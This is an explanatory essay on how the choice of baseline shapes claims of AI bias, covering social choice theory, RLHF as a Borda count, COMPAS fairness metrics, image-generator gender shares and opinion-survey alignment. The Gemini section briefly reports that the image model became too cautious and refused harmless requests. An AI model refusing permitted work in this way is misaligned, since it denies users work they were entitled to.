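Yes-or-no issues cause a different problem. In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a majority of people can be on the losing side most of the time, even when the majority gets its way on every issue. Suppose five voters have these views on three issues:

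| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Times on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | |

"Yes" wins on all three issues, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of them. Plus magazine gives an example with the same structure, in which a household votes on decorating the house, tidying the garden and buying a television.

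Suppose a developer trains a model to give the majority answer on each issue. A tester who compares it with the majority, one question at a time, will find no bias. But the model will disagree with three of the five users on most issues. If the five could choose between this model and one that always answers "no", they would choose the second by three votes to two.

The developer could depart from the majority's answer on one issue. A model that answers yes, yes and no agrees with four of the five voters on two of the three issues, but disagrees with voter 3 on all three. Choosing a different issue would make voter 1 or voter 2 the one who disagrees with the model on everything, and nothing in the votes favours one choice over another.

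*Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* shows that the paradox can't happen when majorities are large. If the winning sides contain at least three quarters of the voters on average, the people who lose on most issues can't be a majority. This is because if more than half of the voters disagreed with more than half of the results, more than a quarter of all the votes would be on the losing side. In the example, the winning sides average 60%. Contested political questions often have majorities below three quarters, so the paradox is possible but not inevitable.

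### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting rule for ranking three or more options can meet all five of these conditions, though each looks modest on its own. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. It must always produce a ranking, with ties allowed, and never a cycle like the one between the three budgets. If everyone prefers one option to another, it must rank that option higher. It must not let one person's preferences always prevail. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

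Every rule for finding a centre therefore has to give something up. Head-to-head majority voting can produce cycles. Black's median avoids cycles by excluding preferences that aren't single-peaked. The Borda count gives up the independence condition. It gives each option points according to how each voter ranks it, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

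Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule can avoid the theorem's impossibility result if it also uses how strongly people feel and compares one person's feelings with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, but the economist Amartya Sen thought they could be necessary for judging what is best for a society.

### Why RLHF behaves like a Borda count

Reward models usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a rater picks response $y$ over response $y'$ with a probability that depends only on the gap between their scores:

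$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The model uses one set of scores for all raters, so it treats disagreement between them as random error around a shared opinion.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that this method ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A response therefore gets a higher score than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons, and that share is its Borda score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that this happens even when designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

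*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, red gets 7 points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A model trained on these preferences would favour red, although three of the five people like blue best.

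The result is easy to upset, as the table shows.

| Change | Red | Blue | Green | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 2 | Red |
| Remove green | 2 | 3 | – | Blue |
| Blue's three supporters pretend to like red least | 4 | 6 | 5 | Blue |
| Reduce each pair to its majority choice, then count wins | 1 | 2 | 0 | Blue |

Removing green makes blue the winner, although nobody wanted green and nobody changed their mind about red or blue. In RLHF, the options are whatever responses the model happened to produce for the raters to compare, so the "centre" that training finds depends on those responses.

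All five people place green directly below red, as they would rank a slightly worse paraphrase of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models often produce many versions of one answer, and that standard reward learning can be sensitive to how many there are. If a pretrained model tends to phrase one side's argument in several ways and the other side's in only one, the number of versions can affect the scores. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone then has to define how similar two responses must be to count as close.

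The third row shows that raters can manipulate a Borda count by lying about their second choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences, but the result could be any participant's opinion.

The last row shows the effect of a step that looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several opinions on each pair of responses and keep only the majority choice. This replaces the Borda count with another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which scores each response by the number of head-to-head contests it wins. In the example, this changes the winner.

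Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong answer because a majority prefers blue. But red is arguably the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people out of five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with strong support and strong opposition. Critics of the rule object that this rewards blandness. On a contested question, it could lead a model to hedge even if most raters would prefer a direct answer.

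The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. The trained model also keeps some of its original tendencies, because developers usually penalise it for moving too far from where it started. In the simplest case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's score. If a model originally answers "dangerous" 90% of the time and "safe" 10%, and the scores triple the odds of "safe" against "dangerous", it will still answer "dangerous" 75% of the time. The model's final position mixes the raters' views with those in the pretraining text.

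Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a rule called maximal lotteries. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in a majority vote, on average. If one response beats all the others head-to-head, it gets a probability of 100%, so blue wins with or without green. If three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. The rule follows a majority well, but it doesn't find a middle position. When voters split 51 to 49 between two responses, it always chooses the one the 51 prefer.

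### How much the average user loses

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. But A's average value is 0.36 and B's is 0.70, so choosing A gives users about half the value they would get from B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this kind of loss distortion and define it as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users could get, on average, only a fifth of the utility that was achievable.

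Their bounds depend on a number, $\beta$, that describes how consistently raters pick the response they value more. Inconsistency helps because people who barely prefer A will sometimes pick B, while people who strongly prefer B almost never pick A, so the vote shares carry some information about how strong the preferences are. In the example, when $\beta$ is 5, A wins 38% of comparisons, so B, the better response, comes out ahead. When $\beta$ is 50, raters almost always pick the response they value more, so A wins 60% and the vote shares no longer reflect the strength of preferences.

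Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$ in some cases. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that approximates maximal lotteries, achieves this limit. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when training can move the model freely, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the model has to stay close to its starting point.

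*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, is more favourable to RLHF. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses raters compared and the responses the model produced before RLHF. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has a distortion proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they differ, the loss grows with the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. They conclude that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". The two papers suggest that developers should worry less about disagreement between raters and more about where the compared responses come from.

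Both papers judge a model by average utility, which is itself a choice of reference point. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about approval from both sides would prefer the first response. A single comparison from each rater can't identify it, because a 50–50 split could mean that the raters are indifferent or that each half detests the other's choice. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell these situations apart.

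### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

If every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model should give it a higher score. The Borda count guarantees this, but a real reward model may not. It can't store a separate score for every possible response, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing the weight on one feature changes many scores at once. If most comparisons concern a disputed feature, the weights that best fit all the comparisons may still give the wrong order for a rare pair that raters agree on.

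Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, examine this problem for models trained on written principles, treating each principle as a voter. Earlier work had shown that a simple linear reward model can prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more complex reward models, including small neural networks of any fixed width, can fail in the same way. They also find that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model's ranking matches every unanimous preference if the comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways in which responses can differ, although it can still contradict a majority.

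These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. They still matter for a developer who writes a specification with several principles and assumes that a response that satisfies every principle better will always score higher.

### The disagreement point in bargaining

Instead of voting, two sides could negotiate. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargaining that starts from the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they fail to agree. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be these fallbacks, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what the parties get from a deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

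$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and value each unit equally. If both get nothing without a deal, the fallback is (0, 0) and the solution is 50/50. If the first party would get 20 without a deal, the fallback is (20, 0). A deal is then worth an extra 80 units, each party gains 40, and the division is 60/40.

Nash's formula treats the parties alike in both cases, so the results differ only because the fallback does. A 60/40 division favours the first party when gains are measured from (0, 0), but an equal division favours the second when they are measured from (20, 0), because the second then gains 50 and the first only 30. We have to decide whether the first party is entitled to its 20 before we can say which division is even-handed.

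The same question arises if supporters and opponents of abortion rights bargain over how a chatbot should answer. One possible fallback is that the chatbot refuses to discuss abortion. If one side has more money and more newspapers, it does better than the other when the chatbot stays silent, like the older child whose father wouldn't intervene in the quarrel. The fallback is then closer to (20, 0) than to (0, 0), and a bargain that starts from it will preserve some of that side's advantage. If the fallback is current law instead, the side the law favours starts ahead.

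The fallback also affects which of the two responses that Halpern and colleagues compare wins. One response gives every user 2, and the other gives half the users 3 and the other half 1. If both halves have a fallback of zero, the product of their gains is 2 × 2 = 4 for the equal response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the unequal one, so the equal response wins. If the half that gets 3 from the unequal response has a fallback of 1.5 instead, the products become 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the unequal response wins.

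### Who belongs to the electorate

All of these results take the group of people as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's problem arises only after someone has fixed both the people and the options. May's anonymity condition requires a rule to treat all voters equally, but doesn't determine who gets a vote. Black's theorem still applies if two people who want tax rates of 60% and 70% join the five in the earlier example, but the median rises from 30% to 40%.

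In RLHF, the electorate is the group of raters a developer or its contractor hires. Users may live in other countries and hold other views. A developer who wants a wider electorate must decide whether to include people who never use the model, and whether to give equal weight to each country or to each person.

Votes can also be given unequal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. On a rule about farm subsidies, this would give farmers more weight than most other people. On abortion, people disagree about who has a stake at all, so choosing the weights would raise the same dispute.

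For questions of fact, mathematics offers some guidance on whom to include. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than any one of them, and larger groups are more reliable still. Three people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more people like them makes it worse. This is a reason to ask toxicologists about the safety of GM food if they are more likely than the public to be right. It doesn't help with questions such as how much a country should spend on defence, which have no correct answer to check the voters against.

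## What research on fairness metrics says about the choice of baseline

Predictions about crime can be checked, unlike opinions on defence spending, because courts can see whether a released defendant was arrested again. Researchers can therefore write rival definitions of "unbiased" as equations and work out whether one risk score can satisfy them all. Usually it can't, and the definitions differ mainly in their reference points.

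### Three comparisons between two groups

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed it and concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes it, replied that it wasn't. Each side had figures to support its case, because each was making a different comparison. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the definitions, which apply to any two groups and any high-risk label:

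- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the label to be equally common in both groups. The reference point is the other group's overall rate, whatever its members go on to do.
- Equal error rates require people who behave alike to face the same chance of a mistake. Among those who don't reoffend, the same share of each group gets the high-risk label, and among those who do, the same share gets the low-risk label. The reference point is people in the other group with the same outcome.
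- Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in both groups. If 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, so should 60% of black defendants with a score of 7. The reference point is people in the other group with the same score. Predictive parity is a similar condition for everyone above a chosen cut-off.

ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates and found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe compared defendants labelled high-risk and found that similar shares of both groups reoffended, a property called predictive parity. Chouldechova checked the records of 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and both findings held up. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal across the whole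 range of cut-offs.

### Why the comparisons conflict

Chouldechova links the quantities in one equation, which holds for each group separately:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk. $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

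Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a $PPV$ of 0.8 and an $FNR$ of 0.2 in both. Only the base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

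In both groups, 80% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, yet a person who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get that label in group A as in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20 would remove that gap, but it would wrongly label 120 more people, and only half of those labelled high-risk in group B would then reoffend. Demographic parity would mean labelling 500 people in group B high-risk, of whom at most 200 would reoffend.

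In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would, by the equation, have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. So most of the disparity that ProPublica found follows from the difference in base rates once the label is equally reliable for both groups. The rest comes from unequal false negative rates, since COMPAS was less likely to give black reoffenders a low-risk label.

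Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a matching result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A few lines of algebra show why these requirements clash. Let $y$ be the average score of reoffenders and $x$ the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so $(1-p)x + py = p$, which rearranges to

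$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be too. The equation can't be rearranged this way when $y = 1$, but then $x$ must be 0 (unless everyone reoffends), so the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Equal base rates and perfect prediction are therefore the only exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of these exceptions. A judge who estimated the risks without software would face the same conflict.

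### Two assumptions about the data

The right comparison depends partly on what the base rates measure. Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing rather than behaviour.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, turn this problem into an explicit choice. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might want applicants with perseverance but have only a questionnaire to measure it. The college must then assume how the measurements relate to the qualities, and Friedler and colleagues describe two possible assumptions.

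The first is "what you see is what you get", the view that the measurements are close to the truth. On this view, if one group of applicants averages 1,200 on an entrance test and another averages 1,100, the first group is better prepared. The college should treat applicants with similar scores alike, and a difference in admission rates is not a sign of bias.

The second assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities that matter, so the 100-point gap comes from the test or from circumstances such as bad schools. On this assumption, the groups should have equal admission rates, and a difference is evidence of bias.

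Each assumption supports a guarantee, which fails if the assumption is wrong. Under the first, a college that treats applicants with similar scores similarly also treats similar people similarly. Under the second, a college that gives the groups similar admissions results avoids discriminating between them. But if the groups really do differ in preparation, equalising admissions penalises the better-prepared group, and if the test is skewed, following the scores carries that skew into admissions.

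Admissions data alone can't show which assumption is true, because they contain only the measurements. Friedler and colleagues cite some outside evidence, research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students. But people can also adopt "we're all equal" as a moral position. They can accept that the groups differ today and still deny that applicants should be disadvantaged by the schools they happened to attend, and more test scores won't resolve a disagreement about that.

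Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside for recidivism because it is hard to justify there, but considers it well suited to hiring and admissions. Setting it aside for recidivism is sensible if a risk score is meant to predict, but less obviously so if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

### Generated pictures of people at work

Image generators make the choice of reference point easy to see, because a request for "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify a gender, but the model still has to depict someone. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that 10% of the engineers drawn by an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, were women. The table compares this share with four reference points. The workforce figure is an official US statistic for 2023, which *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses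 in a later test of the same family of models.

| Reference point | Women among engineers | Gap for a model at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −40 points |
| US workforce | 16% | −6 points |
| All sampled training images of engineers | 25% | −15 points |
| Training images whose captions don't mention gender | 10% | 0 |

The last two rows differ because of how people write captions. In the training data, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A request for "a photo of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so it most closely matches captions that leave gender out.

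Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. That excess fell to 8.66 points when they left out captions that mention gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the requests. When they used the training captions themselves as requests, the excess was 0.68 points. The model was mostly reproducing the imbalance in its data, and the apparent exaggeration came largely from comparing its output with training pictures whose captions didn't match the requests.

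Comparing a model with its training data helps to find the cause of a skew, but a model that perfectly copied a lopsided archive would score zero. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of some 400 million web images and captions. A simple linear formula, based on how often each gender appears alongside particular words in the collection, predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on it. A developer could use that result to decide what to fix, but it doesn't show what share of women among engineers would count as fixed. Seshadri and colleagues accept that comparisons with training data and with the real world "answer fundamentally different questions".

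Using workforce statistics as the baseline still requires choosing which workers to count. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and between 8% and 20% of the "cleaners" were women. They compared this with 46%, a weighted average of two official categories, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). For "scientist", the official figure is 48%, but women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. One model drew women as 18% of its scientists, which is about 2 points below their share of physicists and about 57 points below their share of psychologists.

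The reference point can also change the direction of the bias. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four, 55% of teachers were women, which is slightly more than half but well below the 74% in the US workforce. Anyone correcting the model would have to choose a baseline first, because matching an even split would require fewer women and matching the workforce would require more.

Even the question of whether the models are improving has two answers. Measured against equal shares, the newest model was no better than the oldest, with average distances of 29.1 and 28.9 points. Measured against the workforce, it had improved, under-representing women by 20.4 points on average instead of 27.1. (Part of this difference may come from the distance measure, since the first average uses absolute gaps and the second uses signed ones.)

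The choice of country matters too. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested five image models and found systematic gender bias relative to equal shares. But they found that the models did not exaggerate the gender imbalances in German employment statistics, whereas an earlier study found that models did exaggerate those in US data. The two studies also used different models and occupations, so the choice of country may not explain the whole difference.

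*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) provides enough detail to score the same images against two reference points. Its 75 requests were divided equally between jobs that men dominate, jobs that women dominate and jobs with no strong gender association. The table gives the share of men in the images from three of the models. The last two columns give the average distance from each reference point, in points, across the three kinds of job.

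| | Male-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Distance from 50% | Distance from US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% | 21 | 0 |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 34 | 13 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 60% | 24% | 25 | 8 |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 38% | 11 | 14 |

Over all 75 requests, men make up 47% of the people Gen-4 draws and 49% of those Nova Canvas draws. Gen-4's overall figure is close to half because it draws men in nearly all the male-dominated jobs and women in nearly all the female-dominated ones, and these errors cancel out. By Contreras's measure, Gen-4 exaggerates the imbalance in the US workforce by 44%, while Nova Canvas reduces it by 59%.

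Contreras gives Nova Canvas the highest fairness score because the score measures distance from 50%. Nova Canvas loses its lead when distance is measured from US workforce figures instead. The three models are close on that measure, and each percentage is based on about 25 images, so their exact order could be chance. Contreras also works for the company that makes the test, and used language models to look up the workforce figures. Still, Nova Canvas's advantage depends on treating equal shares as the goal. A model that matched the US workforce would be 21 points from parity, and would count as more biased than Nova Canvas.

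### When a developer trains towards a range of people

Google learned in February 2024 that one reference point won't suit every request. It switched off its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, three weeks after launching the feature, because it had produced inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning failed to account for requests "that should clearly not show a range", such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

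Raghavan was in effect describing several alignment targets: variety when a user asks for someone walking a dog, adherence to the request when a user asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", and accuracy about the period when a user asks for a historical scene. Each target is reasonable for its own kind of request, and the failures came from applying variety to all of them.

### Equal rules and unequal suspensions

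A dispute similar to the one over COMPAS arose after the 2020 US presidential election, when Twitter suspended far more supporters of Donald Trump than of Joe Biden, and many conservatives took this as proof of bias. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature*, on which Mosleh was a researcher, that tested whether the difference in suspensions was evidence of bias.

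One study sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the election in October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. By the standard of demographic parity, that is a large bias against Trump supporters.

The researchers then looked at what the users had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news outlets. Since conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, the team also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By both sets of ratings, the users with Trump hashtags had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to MIT Sloan, the result held even when only Republicans did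 the rating.

A rule that suspended people in proportion to those links, regardless of party, would therefore have produced a ratio of about 4 to 1. This doesn't show that Twitter applied such a rule. Accounts can be suspended for many other reasons, and the researchers say their analysis can't rule out bias by the platforms. They established that the unequal suspensions aren't by themselves evidence of bias, and they say the same would be true if liberals had been suspended more often.

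The lay panels are the most useful part of the design for anyone choosing a reference point. A critic can dismiss a finding that relies on fact-checkers by claiming that they lean left, but that claim is much harder to make about a panel chosen to balance the parties or one made up of Republicans. However, the panels judged whole sites rather than individual stories, so an accurate article from a distrusted site still counted as low-quality.

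The users in the sample were unusually active and don't represent Americans as a whole, but the team found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), also found the partisan difference in assessments from Community Notes, a programme in which users of X (formerly Twitter) judge posts themselves.

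### How far this applies to political viewpoints

A chatbot that corrects users' claims has the same problem as Twitter. Suppose it is as reliable as the risk label in the worked example, so that 80% of the claims it marks as false are false, and it misses 20% of false claims. If half of the factual claims from one party's supporters are false, and a fifth of those from the other party's supporters, the chatbot will wrongly mark 20% of the first group's true claims and 5% of the second's. A careful supporter of the first party would have a legitimate complaint, even though a marked claim is equally likely to be false whichever side it comes from. The developer could equalise the error rates, but the marks would then be less reliable for one side than for the other.

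That reasoning works only if we can tell which claims are false, and people often dispute the fact-checks themselves. It doesn't apply to questions of value at all. "Abortion should be legal" isn't a prediction that comes true or false within two years, so nobody can count false positives or calculate a $PPV$. The impossibility results therefore don't prove that a model can't be even-handed about abortion. Tests that don't need a right answer, such as paired requests, are still possible.

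An opinion poll measures the share of people who hold a view, which is different from a base rate in Chouldechova's equation. There, $p$ is the share of people who will reoffend, and the equivalent for claims is the share that are false. Polls are more like the workforce statistics, which describe who does a job today but don't show whether a model should copy that distribution.

Equal shares are also harder to define for viewpoints than for men and women, because someone has to decide how many viewpoints there are. If there are three positions on abortion (always legal, legal within limits, never legal), equal shares give two thirds of the space to positions that allow it in at least some cases. If the middle position is split into an early limit and a late one, that share rises to three quarters, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

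The assumption that "we're all equal" has less support here as well. We have good reasons to presume that groups of people have similar abilities, and not to penalize them for their upbringing. Opposing factual claims don't deserve the same presumption, because one side can have weaker evidence. On questions of value, Patten defends neutrality as fairness to people, which doesn't require their views to be equally good.

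Finally, a thousand pictures of engineers can include 500 women without any picture contradicting another. But a chatbot that took one side on abortion in half its answers and the other side in the rest would be as inconsistent as the model that gave random answers about GM food.

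## Opinion surveys as the reference point, national and global

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and use opinion surveys to measure how closely the spread of its answers matches the public's. They need many answers because no single answer can match a divided public. Surveys cover hundreds of contested questions and often break the results down by age, income, party or country, so one survey can supply many reference points.

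### Comparing two sets of answers

A survey reports the share of people who chose each option. To get comparable figures for a model, a researcher can give it the question with the options labelled A to D and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. The researcher then rescales those probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives the model's answer distribution.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA on this method. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the score is

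$$1 - \frac{W(D_m, D_h)}{N-1}$$

where $D_m$ is the model's distribution, $D_h$ is the human one and $W$ is the distance between them. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match. A model's representativeness is its average score over all the questions.

Suppose a poll asks how much the government should restrict immigration, and 20% of people answer "a great deal", 40% "a fair amount", 30% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model always answers "a fair amount". To match the public, 20% of its answers would have to move up one option, 30% down one and 10% down two, a total movement of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Its score is 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77.

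| Model's behaviour | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the public's percentages | 0 | 1.00 |
| Picks an option at random | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Always answers "a fair amount" | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| Always answers "not at all" | 1.7 | 0.43 |

A model that ignores the question and picks at random scores higher than one that always gives the public's most common answer.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because many others ignore the order of the options. If everyone surveyed answered "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would score the same under those measures as one that answered "not at all". The choice of measure can change how well a model appears to match a survey. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' predicted survey results with real ones. The fit looked good under one common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence,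 but for most models it was much worse under a chi-square measure.

### The American public

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any of the models were. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

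The models are now obsolete, but one result still matters for anyone using a survey as a reference point. Models trained only on text were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, whereas OpenAI's models with further training on human feedback were closest to liberals and the well-off. The table does not support the apparent implication that the feedback moved the models towards liberals.

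| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (text only) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The model with human feedback was a worse match for every group, although the decline was smaller for liberals. The match probably worsened because the model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and the score penalises certainty when people disagree. For example, it chose the approving answer about President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, far more often than Democrats did.

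Santurkar and colleagues then compared text-davinci-003 with an exaggerated version of each group's opinions, in which nearly everyone gives the group's most common answer. By that standard, the model was close to liberals and moderates. So the model represents Democrats well if the reference point is their most common answer, but poorly if the reference point is the full range of their answers.

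### Other countries and languages

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about politics, religion and morality since 1981. They tested one model from the AI company Anthropic. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

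Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer brought its answers closer to that country's overall, but they were sometimes stereotyped. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. When answering as a Russian, it almost never chose "morally acceptable", although 42.1% of Russians did. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those given in Russia, China or Turkey.

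Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found instead that using a country's local language brought the model closer to that country's answers in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They compared eight models, including GPT-5, with the answers of people in 66 countries to 144 World Values Survey questions, and tested eight languages on ten of those countries. The improvements from using the local language were modest. For example, the average score for China rose from 0.81 to 0.84.

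Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found almost no benefit from language alone. They asked four newer models 101 questions from the same survey and measured how much closer each prompt change brought the models' answers to those of the people surveyed, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance.

| Model | Question in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
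|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
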